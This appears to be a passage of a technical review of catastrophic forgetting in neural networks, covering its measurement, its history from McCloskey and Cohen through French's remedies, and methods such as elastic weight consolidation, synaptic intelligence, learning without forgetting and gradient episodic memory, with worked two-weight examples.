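# Catastrophic forgetting in neural networks: what has been solved and what remains

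## What catastrophic forgetting is and how it is measured

Catastrophic forgetting is the sharp loss of earlier abilities when an artificial neural network trains on new data. A network that tells cats from dogs almost perfectly may do little better than guess at that task after some training on cows and horses. McCloskey and Cohen demonstrated the effect in 1989 and called it catastrophic interference, a name found in older papers. Continual learning, the field that works on this problem, studies how to learn from data that arrive over time and change, while keeping and building on what was learned before.

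Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024) explain in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* that when new data become available after an expensive training run, training on the new data alone damages the network's old abilities. Continuing to train on the old and new data together often gives disappointing results too, so many practitioners periodically retrain the whole network from scratch. They add that preventing forgetting would not be enough, since a useful learner must also adapt quickly and carry knowledge from one problem to the next, without using too much memory or computation.

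### Why the order of the data matters

A neural network computes its answer to an input using many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training uses a loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's answers are on a set of examples. Gradient descent computes how a small change in each weight would affect the loss, moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers it, and repeats with more examples. Each step depends only on the examples used to compute it, so it can worsen the network's answers to other examples without the procedure detecting it.

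In ordinary training, shuffling the data hides a network's tendency to forget. Each small batch is a random sample of the whole dataset, so if an update makes the network worse at classifying dogs, later batches soon include more dogs and correct the damage. If the network trains on all the dogs first and then all the horses, it gets no more dog examples to correct the damage done while it learns horses.

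In *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017) compared training on tasks in sequence with training on the same tasks shuffled together. They built 20 tasks, each with 1,000 pictures of handwritten digits rotated by an angle specific to that task. A small network trained on the shuffled tasks reached 83% accuracy, while the same kind of network trained on one task after another reached 53%. Five passes over each task instead of one raised the shuffled result to 89% but lowered the sequential result to 43%, because the network updated its weights on each task for longer without interruption.

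### A model with two weights

The whole mechanism fits into the model $y = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, with both weights at zero to begin with.

Task A has one example, with input (1, 1) and correct output 2. The model outputs 0. Both inputs equal 1, so both weights have the same influence on the output, and gradient descent raises them by equal amounts. With squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1, the weights go to (0.4, 0.4), then (0.64, 0.64), and settle at (1, 1), where the model outputs 2.

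Task B also has one example, with input (1, 0) and correct answer 0. The model initially answers 1. Because the second input is zero, $w_2$ doesn't affect this answer, so training leaves it unchanged and lowers $w_1$ from 1 to 0. The weights are now (0, 1), which solves B, but the answer to A has changed from 2 to 0 + 1 = 1.

The two tasks do not conflict, because A requires $w_1 + w_2 = 2$, B requires $w_1 = 0$, and the weights (0, 2) satisfy both. Joint training, which mixes the old and new examples, finds those weights. So the model had enough capacity for both tasks, and the order of the examples caused the forgetting. The same is true of larger networks that learn two tasks well when examples of both alternate, which is why van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi reject lack of capacity as the explanation for forgetting.

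Plotted with $w_1$ and $w_2$ as axes, the solutions of A form a sloping line and the solutions of B a vertical one. If gradient descent in a model of this kind runs until the loss is zero, it stops at the solution nearest to its starting point. From (0, 0), the nearest point on A's line is (1, 1), and from there the nearest point on B's line is (0, 1). The lines cross further up, at (0, 2), but nothing in B's data moves the weights towards that point.

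Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out this geometry for linear models with any number of weights, assuming that some setting of the weights solves every task. They showed that the weights never move away from the joint solution. In the example, the distance to (0, 2) shrinks from 2 to about 1.4 to 1, even as the answer to A gets worse. Training on both tasks again therefore helps. Returning to A moves the weights to (0.5, 1.5), returning to B moves them to (0, 1.5), and the answer to A is now 1.5. The next round gives 1.75. They proved that forgetting shrinks towards zero when tasks recur in a fixed cycle or in random order. They also constructed long sequences of tasks, each seen only once, in which the model loses almost everything it had learned.

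How much two tasks interfere depends on the angle between their inputs. If B's input had been (1, −1), at a right angle to A's, training on B would have moved the weights along the line of solutions to A and left A's answer unchanged. If it had pointed the same way as A's, training on B would have changed nothing. Forgetting after one pass over each task is proportional to $\cos^2\theta\,(1-\cos^2\theta)$, which peaks at 45 degrees, the angle between (1, 1) and (1, 0) in the toy example. These results are theorems about linear models and carry over to deep networks only in special cases, such as extremely wide networks, though some experiments on deep networks also suggest that half-similar tasks interfere most.

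### Scoring a sequence of tasks

Real networks have millions or billions of weights, so nobody can draw the lines, and researchers measure behaviour instead. The usual method, which comes from Lopez-Paz and Ranzato, is to test the network on all the tasks after it trains on each one, including those still to come, and record the accuracies in a table. The table below uses invented numbers for three tasks in which the network chooses between two options, so guessing scores 50%.

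| Accuracy (%) | on task 1 | on task 2 | on task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any training | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| After training on task 1 | 90 | 60 | 50 |
| After training on task 2 | 94 | 88 | 64 |
| After training on task 3 | 70 | 80 | 96 |

The four summary metrics below use $R_{i,j}$ for the accuracy on task $j$ after training through task $i$, $b_j$ for the accuracy on task $j$ before any training, and $T$ for the number of tasks.

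$$\text{average accuracy} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T} R_{T,j}$$

$$\text{backward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(R_{T,j}-R_{j,j}\right)$$

$$\text{forgetting} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=1}^{T-1}\left(\max_{t<T}R_{t,j}-R_{T,j}\right)$$

$$\text{forward transfer} = \frac{1}{T-1}\sum_{j=2}^{T}\left(R_{j-1,j}-b_j\right)$$

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, 82%. Backward transfer measures how later learning affects earlier tasks, by comparing accuracy just after each task was learned with accuracy at the end of training. Accuracy fell from 90% to 70% on task 1 and from 88% to 80% on task 2, an average change of −14 points. Forward transfer measures how earlier learning affects later tasks. Just before training on each task began, accuracy was 60% on task 2 and 64% on task 3, compared with 50% for guessing, an average gain of 12 points.

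Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018) introduced the forgetting measure in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*. It compares the network's final accuracy on a task with its best earlier accuracy on that task. Task 1 peaked at 94% after training on task 2 raised it slightly, then ended at 70%, so its loss is 24 points and the average forgetting is 16. Backward transfer misses that temporary gain. As *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* (2026) explains, forgetting is always at least as large as the drop that backward transfer records, because the best past score cannot be lower than the score just after training. These definitions are still used, but sign conventions vary. For instance, *Brain-Inspired Hierarchical Modularity for General Continual Learning* (2026) reports a "negative backward transfer" for which lower is better.

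Each of these measures can mislead on its own. A network that scores 0% on the first of two tasks and 100% on the second has the same average accuracy as one that does the reverse, though the first network forgot the old task and the second never learned the new one. Backward transfer favors methods that learn poorly, because they have little accuracy to lose. A method that drops from 5% to 3% on an old task loses two points, while one that drops from 95% to 70% loses twenty-five but is still far more accurate. *Beyond Single-Model Optimization* (2026), which studies agents that learn from rewards, therefore measures forgetting only on tasks the agent had mastered and also reports how many there were.

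A model can also get a good forgetting score because it did poorly on the tasks to begin with. In *CLIMB* (2026), a comparison of image models that learn without labels, all six methods had negative forgetting, meaning that old tasks improved as training went on. The paper warns that this does not show how high the final accuracies are. A score taken only at the end of training also misses a collapse in the middle that later training repairs, a problem that *Don't Forget the Critic* (2026) raises for agents that cycle through the same tasks several times. Because of these gaps, the full table of results is more informative than any summary of it.

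### The stability-plasticity dilemma

Freezing a network's weights gives a perfect forgetting score, but the network then learns nothing more. Carpenter and Grossberg (1986), in *Adaptive Resonance Theory*, called this tension the stability-plasticity dilemma, in which a system must be plastic enough to learn about significant new events yet stay stable in the face of irrelevant or familiar ones. Mermillod, Bugaiska and Bonin (2013), in *The stability-plasticity dilemma*, place catastrophic forgetting at one end of a continuum and entrenchment at the other. In entrenchment, the items a network was trained on first become so fixed that it learns later ones less well. Psychologists have found something similar in people, who process words learned early in life faster and more accurately than words learned late.

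Chaudhry and colleagues measured the second kind of failure by intransigence, which is the accuracy a jointly trained network reaches on the newest task minus the accuracy of the network that learned in sequence. If joint training scored 98% on task 3 in the table above, the intransigence would be 2 percentage points. Long training can also make a network worse at learning, even when nobody is trying to protect its old abilities. This is called loss of plasticity.

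The dilemma is easy to overstate, because a network can stay stable on A while its weights change. In the two-weight example, plain training on B moves one weight by 1 and damages A. Moving from (1, 1) to (0, 2) changes both weights by 1, which is a longer distance, yet A's answer stays at 2 throughout. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) makes the general point for deep linear networks that many different settings of the weights compute the same function, so the dilemma need not hold for the network as a whole even where it holds for a single connection. On this view, plain training on B damages A because it lacks information about where A's solutions lie, and a remedy has to supply that information.

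*Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) treats a drop in score as a failure only if new learning has damaged an ability that is still useful. A model that has learned the name of a new prime minister, for example, should stop giving the old one. The standard metrics do not distinguish such an update from a loss, and most benchmarks avoid the problem by using tasks that never go out of date.

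### Two reference points and three settings

Experiments usually compare a new method with two simple procedures. Plain fine-tuning continues training the network on the new data without any measure against forgetting, while joint training uses all the old and new data together. A method is successful to the extent that it improves on fine-tuning and approaches the performance of joint training without access to all the old data.

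The size of the gap depends heavily on what the network has to do in the test. For example, a network might be trained on the digits 0 to 9 in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, and then tested on a picture of a 3. In task-incremental learning, the network is given the pair, 2 and 3, and only has to choose between those two digits. In domain-incremental learning, it isn't given the pair and doesn't need it, because the question is the same for every pair, such as whether the digit is even or odd. In class-incremental learning, it has to identify which of the ten digits is shown, so it must also infer the pair.

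Van de Ven and Tolias set out this division in *Three scenarios for continual learning* (2019) because researchers using the same pictures were often testing different things. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias then ran the digit test in all three settings with the same basic network in *Three types of incremental learning* (2022). The figures are accuracies at the end of training, averaged over the five pairs.

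| Setting | Question at test time | Plain fine-tuning | Joint training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task-incremental | 2 or 3? | 84.3% | 99.7% |
| Domain-incremental | Even or odd? | 60.1% | 98.6% |
| Class-incremental | Which of the ten digits? | 19.9% | 98.2% |

The scores in the middle column probably reflect perfect accuracy on the last pair and varying accuracy on the four older ones. Getting every older pair wrong would give 20%, almost exactly the class-incremental result. Guessing at random between the two options in each older pair would give 60%, the domain-incremental result. In the task-incremental setting, accuracy on the older pairs must still average around 80%.

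The class-incremental collapse happens because the network has one output per digit. While it trains on 8 and 9, no other digit is ever the right answer, so every step pushes the other eight outputs down. Preserving the old knowledge perfectly would not be enough, because a network that has learned to tell 0 from 1, and later 2 from 3, has never had to tell 1 from 2. Forward transfer also loses its usual meaning here. *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning* points out that a network trained from scratch scores near zero on it simply because it has no working outputs yet for classes it has not been trained on. The paper tests the network's internal features instead.

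Task-incremental learning, by contrast, is too easy a test. Because the task is known, a separate small network can be trained for each one, so nothing can be forgotten. In the 2022 digit experiments, this approach scored 99.6% with the same total number of weights as the single shared network. It is a much fairer baseline than plain fine-tuning, and a method that scores lower has gained nothing from sharing one network between tasks.

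Joint training also has to be used carefully as a yardstick, because its own accuracy can be low. On a harder test with 100 classes of small colour photographs, introduced ten at a time, plain fine-tuning reached 7.7% accuracy in the class-incremental setting, but joint training reached only 49.8%. Roughly half of fine-tuning's errors were therefore not due to forgetting.

All of these tests have sharp borders between tasks, but real data seldom do. The mix of examples may change gradually, or an old task may come back. Van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias argue that the three settings still apply in such cases, and that a real problem can combine them. For example, a program that sorts a company's mail may have to handle both new categories and new wording in the old ones.

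## 1989 to 1999: the discovery and the first remedies

McCloskey and Cohen discovered how severe forgetting could be when they taught a small network to add. The network had 28 input units to encode a problem such as 4 + 1, output units for the sum, and 50 hidden units in between. Each unit holds one number, its activation, and passes it on through the weights. They trained the network on the 17 "ones" facts, from 1 + 1 to 9 + 1 and from 1 + 2 to 1 + 9, until it got them all right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts alone and kept testing it on the ones.

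*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of work on the problem, reports that accuracy on the ones fell from 100% to 20% within five rounds of training on the twos. After five more rounds it was 1%, and by round 15 the network got none of the ones right. Accuracy also fell in the first rounds on 1 + 2 and 2 + 1, even though they belong to both sets.

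McCloskey and Cohen adapted their second experiment from research on human memory. In 1959 Barnes and Underwood asked people to learn pairs made of a nonsense syllable and an adjective, such as "dax" with "regal", and then to learn new adjectives for the same syllables. McCloskey and Cohen gave a network the same kind of task, with an extra input to indicate which list it should answer from. McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly (1995) compared the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex*. People still recalled more than half of the first list when they had learned the second as well as they were going to. The network lost the first list almost completely before it got a single answer right on the second, though it learned both lists without trouble when it trained on them together.

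McCloskey and Cohen then tried to reduce the forgetting by changing the number of hidden units, the size of the training steps and the target values of the outputs, training longer on the first list, and freezing some of the weights. None of this helped enough. The two-weight model shows why extra practice doesn't help. Once the model answers A correctly, its loss is zero, so further training on A leaves the weights at (1, 1), and training on B does the same damage. In real networks, too, 1,000 rounds of practice gave no more protection than 100, according to French (1991), in *Using Semi-Distributed Representations to Overcome Catastrophic Forgetting in Connectionist Networks*.

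### Why psychologists cared

In the 1980s many psychologists hoped that neural networks, which they called connectionist models, would explain how the mind works. Children learn to add one before they learn to add two, and learning the second does not make them forget the first. A network that could learn both only when the examples were mixed together was a poor model of how children learn. A small change to the model seemed unlikely to fix this, because the shared weights that caused the forgetting also let networks apply what they had learned to new cases.

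Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found the same rapid forgetting in networks that had to recognise items they had studied. Such a network learns to reproduce each studied item as its output, and an item counts as familiar if the copy is close. Ratcliff also found that learning more could make the networks worse at telling studied items from new ones, whereas people get better at it. Sharkey and Sharkey (1995) later described how this can happen. A network that has learned to copy enough items can copy any item, so every item looks familiar. They called this catastrophic remembering, and French's review reported no remedy for it.

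Hetherington and Seidenberg (1989), in *Is There "Catastrophic Interference" in Connectionist Networks?*, questioned whether the networks had lost as much as the early studies reported. Those studies counted an item as forgotten if even one output unit was more than 0.5 away from its target. Hetherington and Seidenberg proposed measuring "savings" instead, an idea from Ebbinghaus's memory research of 1885, meaning how much faster a network relearns old material than it learned it the first time. Networks that failed the strict test often relearned the old items very quickly, so much of the knowledge must still have been in the weights. Later work found cases in which relearning was slow, so their results weakened the original claim without refuting it.

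Living brains may sometimes forget catastrophically too. French's review describes rats that learned to expect food 40 seconds after a signal, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They switched back to 40 seconds no faster than they had switched to 8, as if they had kept nothing from the first lesson. Rats that had learned both delays mixed together could later switch between them quickly. French thought it reasonable to conclude that the first group had forgotten catastrophically, and that the order of training had caused this, as it does in networks.

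### Reducing the overlap between patterns

In 1991, French traced the forgetting to overlap between the network's internal representations, the patterns of activation that different inputs produce in the hidden units. He measured the overlap of two patterns by taking the smaller of the two activations at each unit and averaging the results. For (0.2, 0.1, 0.9, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.0, 1.0, 0.2), the overlap is (0.2 + 0.0 + 0.9 + 0.1)/4 = 0.3. For (1, 0, 0, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 0) it is zero, and learning one does not disturb the other's output. Training changes a weight in proportion to the activation that passes through it, so a silent unit's outgoing weights do not change, just as the zero input in the two-weight example left $w_2$ unchanged.

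French's remedy, activation sharpening, adjusts the network on each training example to favour patterns in which a few units are very active and the rest are nearly inactive.

1. Feed the input forward and record the activation $A$ of each hidden unit.
2. Raise the $k$ most active units to $A + \alpha(1 - A)$ and lower the others to $A - \alpha A$. With $\alpha = 0.2$, the value French used, 0.9 becomes 0.92 and 0.1 becomes 0.08.
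3. Treat the difference between the old and the sharpened activations as an error, and adjust the weights between input and hidden units to reduce it.
4. Train on the example in the ordinary way.

French tested this on a network with eight hidden units that learned eleven associations and then one more. When tested on one of the original eleven, the network did badly at first, so French counted the training cycles it needed to relearn that association. An ordinary network needed 330 on average. Sharpening one unit cut this to 81 and sharpening two cut it to 53, but sharpening three raised it to 175, and sharpening four gave no benefit. French suggested sharpening the smallest number of units that still allows a distinct pattern for every input. Eight units give only 8 patterns with one active unit but 28 with two, so for twelve associations the rule selects two, the number that worked best.

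At a 1993 workshop, which he summarised in *Catastrophic interference in connectionist networks*, French conceded that sharpening did not work for large sets of data, because there are too few sparse patterns to represent them. Researchers disagreed about whether it also made networks worse at generalising. French had called this trade-off inevitable in 1991, and McClelland and colleagues agreed, since what a network learns about robins can help with sparrows only if the two patterns overlap. Lewandowsky reported simulations at the workshop in which sharpening reduced interference without hurting generalisation, though methods that made each hidden unit respond to a narrower range of inputs did hurt it. By 1999 French was again listing poorer generalisation as a drawback of sparse patterns.

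### Rehearsal without the old data

Mixing some old examples into the new training, which psychologists called rehearsal, reduced forgetting in every version that researchers tried, but it requires keeping the old examples. In 1995, Robins introduced pseudorehearsal, which removes that requirement. Before the new training starts, the method feeds random inputs to the trained network and stores each one with the network's output. The network then trains on these pairs, which Robins called pseudopatterns, together with the new examples, which keeps its overall behaviour roughly the same while it learns.

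In the two-weight model, the weights after task A are (1, 1), so a random input of (1, 2) gives the output 3. Training on this pair together with task B changes the weights to (0, 1.5). The model then gets B right and answers 1.5 for A, compared with 1 after plain training on B and the correct answer, 2, after rehearsing A itself. If the random input is (2, 1) instead, the weights become (0, 3) and the answer to A is 3, which is as far off as after plain training. The protection therefore depends on how closely the random inputs resemble the real ones. Consistent with this, French reports in his review that pseudopatterns work less well than the original examples, and asks how to improve them. Modern replay methods mostly use stored examples or a trained generator instead of random inputs.

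### A fast memory and a slow one

McClelland and colleagues took catastrophic forgetting as a clue to why mammals have two memory systems, one in the hippocampus and one in the neocortex, the brain's large outer layer. In the 1950s surgeons removed much of the hippocampal system of the patient HM. He could no longer form lasting memories of events and had lost those from the weeks and months before the operation, but he kept older ones. In two studies of rats, damage to the hippocampus within a day of learning reduced performance to chance, while later damage did much less harm. Memories thus seem to depend on the hippocampus at first and gradually become independent of it.

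Their explanation is that the cortex has to learn slowly. Suppose that a connection should record how strongly two units tend to be active together. A simple learning rule is

$$\Delta w_{ij} = \epsilon\,(a_i a_j - w_{ij})$$

where $a_i$ and $a_j$ are the activations and $\epsilon$ is the step size. With $\epsilon = 1$, each experience overwrites everything before it. With $\epsilon = 0.01$, the weight is a running average over roughly the last hundred experiences, which is a far better estimate of what is generally true. But a learner that takes such small steps can't remember something that happened once. In their theory the hippocampus does that job. It stores each event quickly, in sparse patterns that overlap little, and later reactivates it many times, including during sleep. Each reactivation changes the cortex slightly.

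They showed the danger of learning too quickly with a network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin can grow, move and fly. They then taught it that a penguin is a bird that can swim but cannot fly. When the network trained on the penguin facts alone, it learned them fast, but it began to treat all animals, and to a lesser extent plants, as swimmers that could not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, because that description fits them, and its answers about birds got much worse. When they instead added the penguin facts to the full set and kept training on all of it, the network learned about penguins more slowly, with very little interference.

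The simulation is good evidence for introducing new facts gradually, mixed in with old ones. It is weaker as a model of the brain, because every old fact remained available for retraining. McClelland and colleagues assumed that everyday experience keeps repeating old facts, while the hippocampus repeats new ones. They had evidence that hippocampal cells that fired together while rats explored did so again during sleep, but little direct evidence that this reactivation reached the cortex.

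In 1997 French and, independently, Ans and Rousset combined this theory with Robins's technique. Both systems paired a network for new material with one for long-term storage. The two networks exchanged pseudopatterns, so the old knowledge no longer had to be supplied from outside. Both systems forgot gradually, as people do.

### The neglected result on pretraining

McRae and Hetherington pointed out in 1993 that the comparison with people was unfair, because an adult who memorises a list of words already knows a language, while the networks began with random weights. They therefore first trained a network on a large sample of the same kind of items it would later learn in sequence. Hetherington reported at the 1993 workshop that the interference, measured by savings, virtually disappeared.

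French gives two reasons why prior knowledge reduces forgetting. First, it led the network to represent new items with less overlap than an untrained network would, the same effect that sharpening was designed to produce. Second, a random sample from a regular domain is enough to teach the regularities, so a new item resembles familiar ones and requires only small weight changes. Brousse and Smolensky had reached a similar conclusion in 1989 for structured domains such as language.

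Both reasons apply only when there is some structure to learn, and an arbitrary pairing such as "dax" with "regal" has very little. It is also easier to show retention with the savings measure than with a test of immediate recall. Even so, this finding is the closest of any from the period to how people build AI systems today. Ramasesh, Lewkowycz and Dyer (2022), in *Effect of Model and Pretraining Scale on Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, found that large pretrained networks forget far less than networks that start from random weights. *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, a recent essay on the field's history, calls the 1993 paper relatively unknown.

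### What seemed settled by 1999

In his review, French treated it as known that forgetting came from overlapping patterns in a single set of shared weights, and that the same sharing let networks generalise. He also considered it established that rehearsal works, even with pseudopatterns. He was more cautious about a lasting solution, describing two separate, constantly interacting networks as one possible answer but saying it was "far from obvious" that this was the only one.

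The two-weight model forgets even though its performance varies smoothly with its weights, and so do the larger linear models that Evron and colleagues studied. This contradicts French's argument that forgetting would not be a problem in such networks. He blamed "weight cliffs", places where a small change in the weights ruins earlier learning. His evidence was an experiment by Kolen and Pollack in which tiny changes to a network's starting weights greatly altered how long it took to learn, but the experiment did not measure forgetting.

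The review ended with open questions, including how close a single distributed network could come to generalising well, distinguishing old items from new ones and resisting catastrophic forgetting at the same time.

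## 2013 to 2019: protecting the weights that old tasks use

Neural networks became popular again after 2006 as deep learning, but for some years few researchers studied how much the new networks forgot. In *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks* (2013), Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues trained networks on one task and then on another. They used two training procedures and four kinds of hidden unit, with 25 random configurations of each combination, and did this for three pairs of tasks. In the first pair, the network judged whether Amazon reviews were positive, for one type of product and then for another. The second pair combined reviews with handwritten digits. In the third, the network classified the same digits twice, with the pixels in a different order the second time.

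The third design became Permuted MNIST. MNIST is a standard collection of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits. For each task, the experimenter picks one random rearrangement of the pixel positions and applies it to every image. The results look like noise to a person, but every first-layer unit in a simple network connects to every pixel, so it makes no difference which pixels are neighbours, and each task is exactly as hard as the original. Researchers could therefore produce as many equally difficult tasks as they liked. In *Re-evaluating Continual Learning Scenarios* (2018), Hsu, Liu and Kira called it the most widely adopted experiment in the field.

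Goodfellow and colleagues found that dropout, which switches off a random selection of units at each training step, gave the best results on all three pairs, both in retaining the old task and in learning the new one. They suspected that this was mostly because dropout works best with larger networks, which have spare capacity. But on the dissimilar pair, dropout usually favoured smaller networks and still helped, which they could not explain. Dropout was no longer enough when networks learned more than two permutations in a row, and researchers began to design methods specifically to reduce forgetting.

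### Elastic weight consolidation

A large network can solve a given task with many different settings of its weights, so there is probably a solution to task B close to the one it has already found for task A. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues, 2016), a DeepMind paper, used this idea to develop elastic weight consolidation (EWC). As the network learns B, EWC pulls each weight toward its old value, and pulls harder on weights that matter more for A. Experiments on mice partly inspired the method. When a mouse learns a skill, some of its synapses grow and stay enlarged while it learns other things, and erasing the enlarged parts erases the skill.

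The stiffness of the springs comes from Bayes' rule. Think of training as a search for the most probable weights $\theta$ given the data $D$:

$$\log p(\theta\mid D)=\log p(D\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta)-\log p(D)$$

The first term on the right is minus the loss, since the weights with the lowest loss are those that make the correct answers most probable. The second term is how plausible the weights were before any data came in. Now split the data into two independent parts, $D_A$ and $D_B$. All the terms that depend on A combine into one:

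$$\log p(\theta\mid D)=\log p(D_B\mid\theta)+\log p(\theta\mid D_A)+\text{constant}$$

A network can therefore learn from both tasks using only B's data and the distribution $p(\theta\mid D_A)$. If that distribution were known exactly, discarding A's data would lose no information about the weights.

For a real network nobody can compute it exactly, so EWC approximates it around the weights $\theta^*$ at which training on A ended. These weights are at a peak of the distribution, where the slope is zero, and close to a peak a smooth curve looks like an upside-down parabola. (This is the Laplace approximation.) How sharply the parabola bends is given by a matrix with one entry for every pair of weights, which for a million weights means a trillion entries. EWC keeps only the diagonal, one number $F_i$ for each weight. With the signs reversed, so that there is a loss to minimise, the result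 is

$$L(\theta)=L_B(\theta)+\sum_i\frac{\lambda}{2}F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_i^*)^2$$

The factor $\lambda$ sets how much the old task counts compared with the new one. The derivation gives $\lambda=1$, but in practice researchers tune it.

$F_i$ is the Fisher information of weight $i$, defined as

$$F_i=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(\frac{\partial\log p_\theta(y\mid x)}{\partial\theta_i}\right)^2\right]_{\theta=\theta^*}$$

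Here $x$ is an input from task A and $y$ is an answer drawn from the probabilities the network assigns. A weight has high Fisher information if a small change in it shifts those probabilities a lot. If the probabilities stay the same, its Fisher information is zero and it can change freely. Near a minimum of the loss, Fisher information equals the loss's second derivative, the curvature needed for the approximation. It is never negative, and computing it requires only the first derivatives that training already computes. A common method is to go through A's data once more at the end of training, take the network's most likely label for each example, and average the squared derivatives.

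### The penalty on the two-weight model

After task A, the two-weight model has weights (1, 1). A's loss is $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, and its second derivative is 2 for either weight, so $F_1=F_2=2$. B's loss is $w_1^2$. With $\lambda=1$, EWC therefore minimises

$$w_1^2+(w_1-1)^2+(w_2-1)^2$$

The minimum is at (0.5, 1). The model outputs 1.5 for A, where 2 is correct, and 0.5 for B, where 0 is correct, so it has solved neither task. Tuning $\lambda$ doesn't help, because the first weight settles at $\lambda/(1+\lambda)$ and the second stays at 1, so the two errors always add up to 1. A large $\lambda$ gives a small error on A and a large error on B, and a small $\lambda$ does the opposite.

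The off-diagonal entries of the full Fisher matrix are also 2, which reflects the fact that a rise in $w_2$ can make up for a fall in $w_1$. With them included, the penalty becomes $(w_1+w_2-2)^2$, which is A's own loss, and the minimum for any positive $\lambda$ is (0, 2), where the model solves both tasks. So Bayes' rule works here, and the damage comes from dropping the off-diagonal entries. The example is extreme because it has only two weights and A depends only on their sum. A large network may have many weights that A barely uses, and then the diagonal penalty leaves enough freedom to learn B.

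### What EWC achieved

Kirkpatrick and colleagues trained a network in sequence on three Permuted MNIST tasks, which differ only in pixel order. With ordinary training, the network forgot the earlier tasks. Penalizing changes to all weights equally reduced the forgetting but left too little capacity for the new task. When they scaled the penalty on each weight by its Fisher information, the network learned each new task and kept the old ones, and its error rate grew only modestly over a longer sequence. They also found that when two tasks had very different pixel orders, the network used mostly separate weights for them in the early layers and shared weights near the output, where the ten digits are the same for every task.

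The next test, on Atari video games, was much harder. One network learned ten games in random order, with returns to earlier games. Each game earned at most 1 point, for human-level play, so the maximum total was 10. Without EWC the total stayed below 1, because the network could never play more than one game well at a time. With EWC it learned several, though it scored lower than ten separately trained networks. Besides the EWC penalty, the agent relied on a module that recognised which game it was playing, a few weights reserved for each game and a separate store of recent experience for each game.

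To find out why elastic weight consolidation (EWC) fell short, Kirkpatrick et al. trained a network on a single game and added random noise to its weights. Noise that spared the weights with high Fisher information did less harm than noise spread evenly, so the measure tracks importance. But noise confined to directions that should not have mattered according to the Fisher information did as much harm as the noise that spared those weights. They concluded that EWC is overconfident about which weights are unimportant.

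For a third task, Kirkpatrick and colleagues proposed keeping a separate penalty for each old task. In 2018 Huszár pointed out that Bayes' rule gives a single penalty, centred on the most recent weights, with the Fisher values of all earlier tasks added together. The weights after B already reflect what A required, so a separate penalty for A counts it twice. Kirkpatrick and colleagues replied that their version was empirically valid. The memory and computation required for the single penalty don't grow with the number of tasks. In the tests on pairs of digits in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, the two versions scored within half a point of each other.

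Loke, Quadri and colleagues (2025) repeated the original experiment with permuted and rotated digits. They again found much less forgetting than with plain training, though the network learned new tasks slightly more slowly.

### Two relatives: synaptic intelligence and learning without forgetting

*Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence* (Zenke, Poole and Ganguli, 2017) kept EWC's penalty for moving important weights away from their old values, but measured importance throughout training instead of once at the end. At each step, the method multiplies the change in a weight by the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, which gives the weight's share of the fall in the loss. After training, it divides each weight's total by the square of the distance the weight has moved, and uses the result as the strength of that weight's penalty. This needs no extra pass through the data.

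In the two-weight model, A's loss falls from 4 to 0 as both weights rise from 0 to 1. The method attributes 2 of that drop to each weight, and each weight moved by 1, so each stiffness is 2. With the strength set to 1, training on B stops at (2/3, 1), another compromise that solves neither task. Like EWC, the method scores each weight separately, so it misses interactions between weights.

*Learning without Forgetting* (Li and Hoiem, 2016) constrains the network's outputs instead of its weights. The method first runs the new task's images through the old network and records the outputs. It then adds a new output layer and trains the whole network to give the correct answers on the new task while the old output layer continues to give the recorded ones. This resembles the pseudorehearsal of 1995, but uses real images from the new task instead of random inputs. In most of the paper's experiments,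 the method beat plain fine-tuning on both the old and new tasks, and it came close to joint training.

The weakness of Learning without Forgetting is that the new images may contain little information about the old task. An old classifier's responses to new images are informative when all the tasks use photographs, but in Permuted MNIST each task's inputs are unrelated to the others'. In van de Ven and Tolias's tests on Permuted MNIST with the task known, the method scored 69.8%, compared with 81.8% for training with no protection against forgetting.

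### Checking each step against a few old examples

Gradient episodic memory (GEM), which Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced in 2017, stores a small number of examples from each old task. It uses them to check each training step. Before an update, GEM computes the gradient on the new data and the gradient on each old task's stored examples. If the angle between the new gradient and every old one is at most 90 degrees, the step should not raise any old loss, and it goes ahead. Otherwise GEM replaces the new gradient $g$ with the nearest vector $\tilde g$ that meets the condition:

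$$\min_{\tilde g}\ \tfrac12\lVert g-\tilde g\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad\langle\tilde g,g_k\rangle\ge 0\ \text{ for every old task } k$$

Even for a network with a million weights, the problem has an equivalent form with only one unknown per old task, which is quick to solve. Most of the computation goes into calculating a gradient for every old task at every step.

In the two-weight model, GEM stores A's single example. At (1, 1) A's loss and gradient are both zero, so GEM does not constrain the first step on B. With a step size of 0.1, that step moves the weights to (0.8, 1), and A's answer drops to 1.8. An ordinary gradient step on B would now lower $w_1$ alone and reduce A's answer further, so GEM takes the nearest permitted step, which lowers $w_1$ and raises $w_2$ by the same amount. The weights move along the line $w_1+w_2=1.8$ until they reach (0, 1.8), where B is right and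 A is off by 0.2. With a step size of 0.01, A would be off by 0.02. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also add a small push in favour of the old tasks, which brings A's answer back to 2 in this example.

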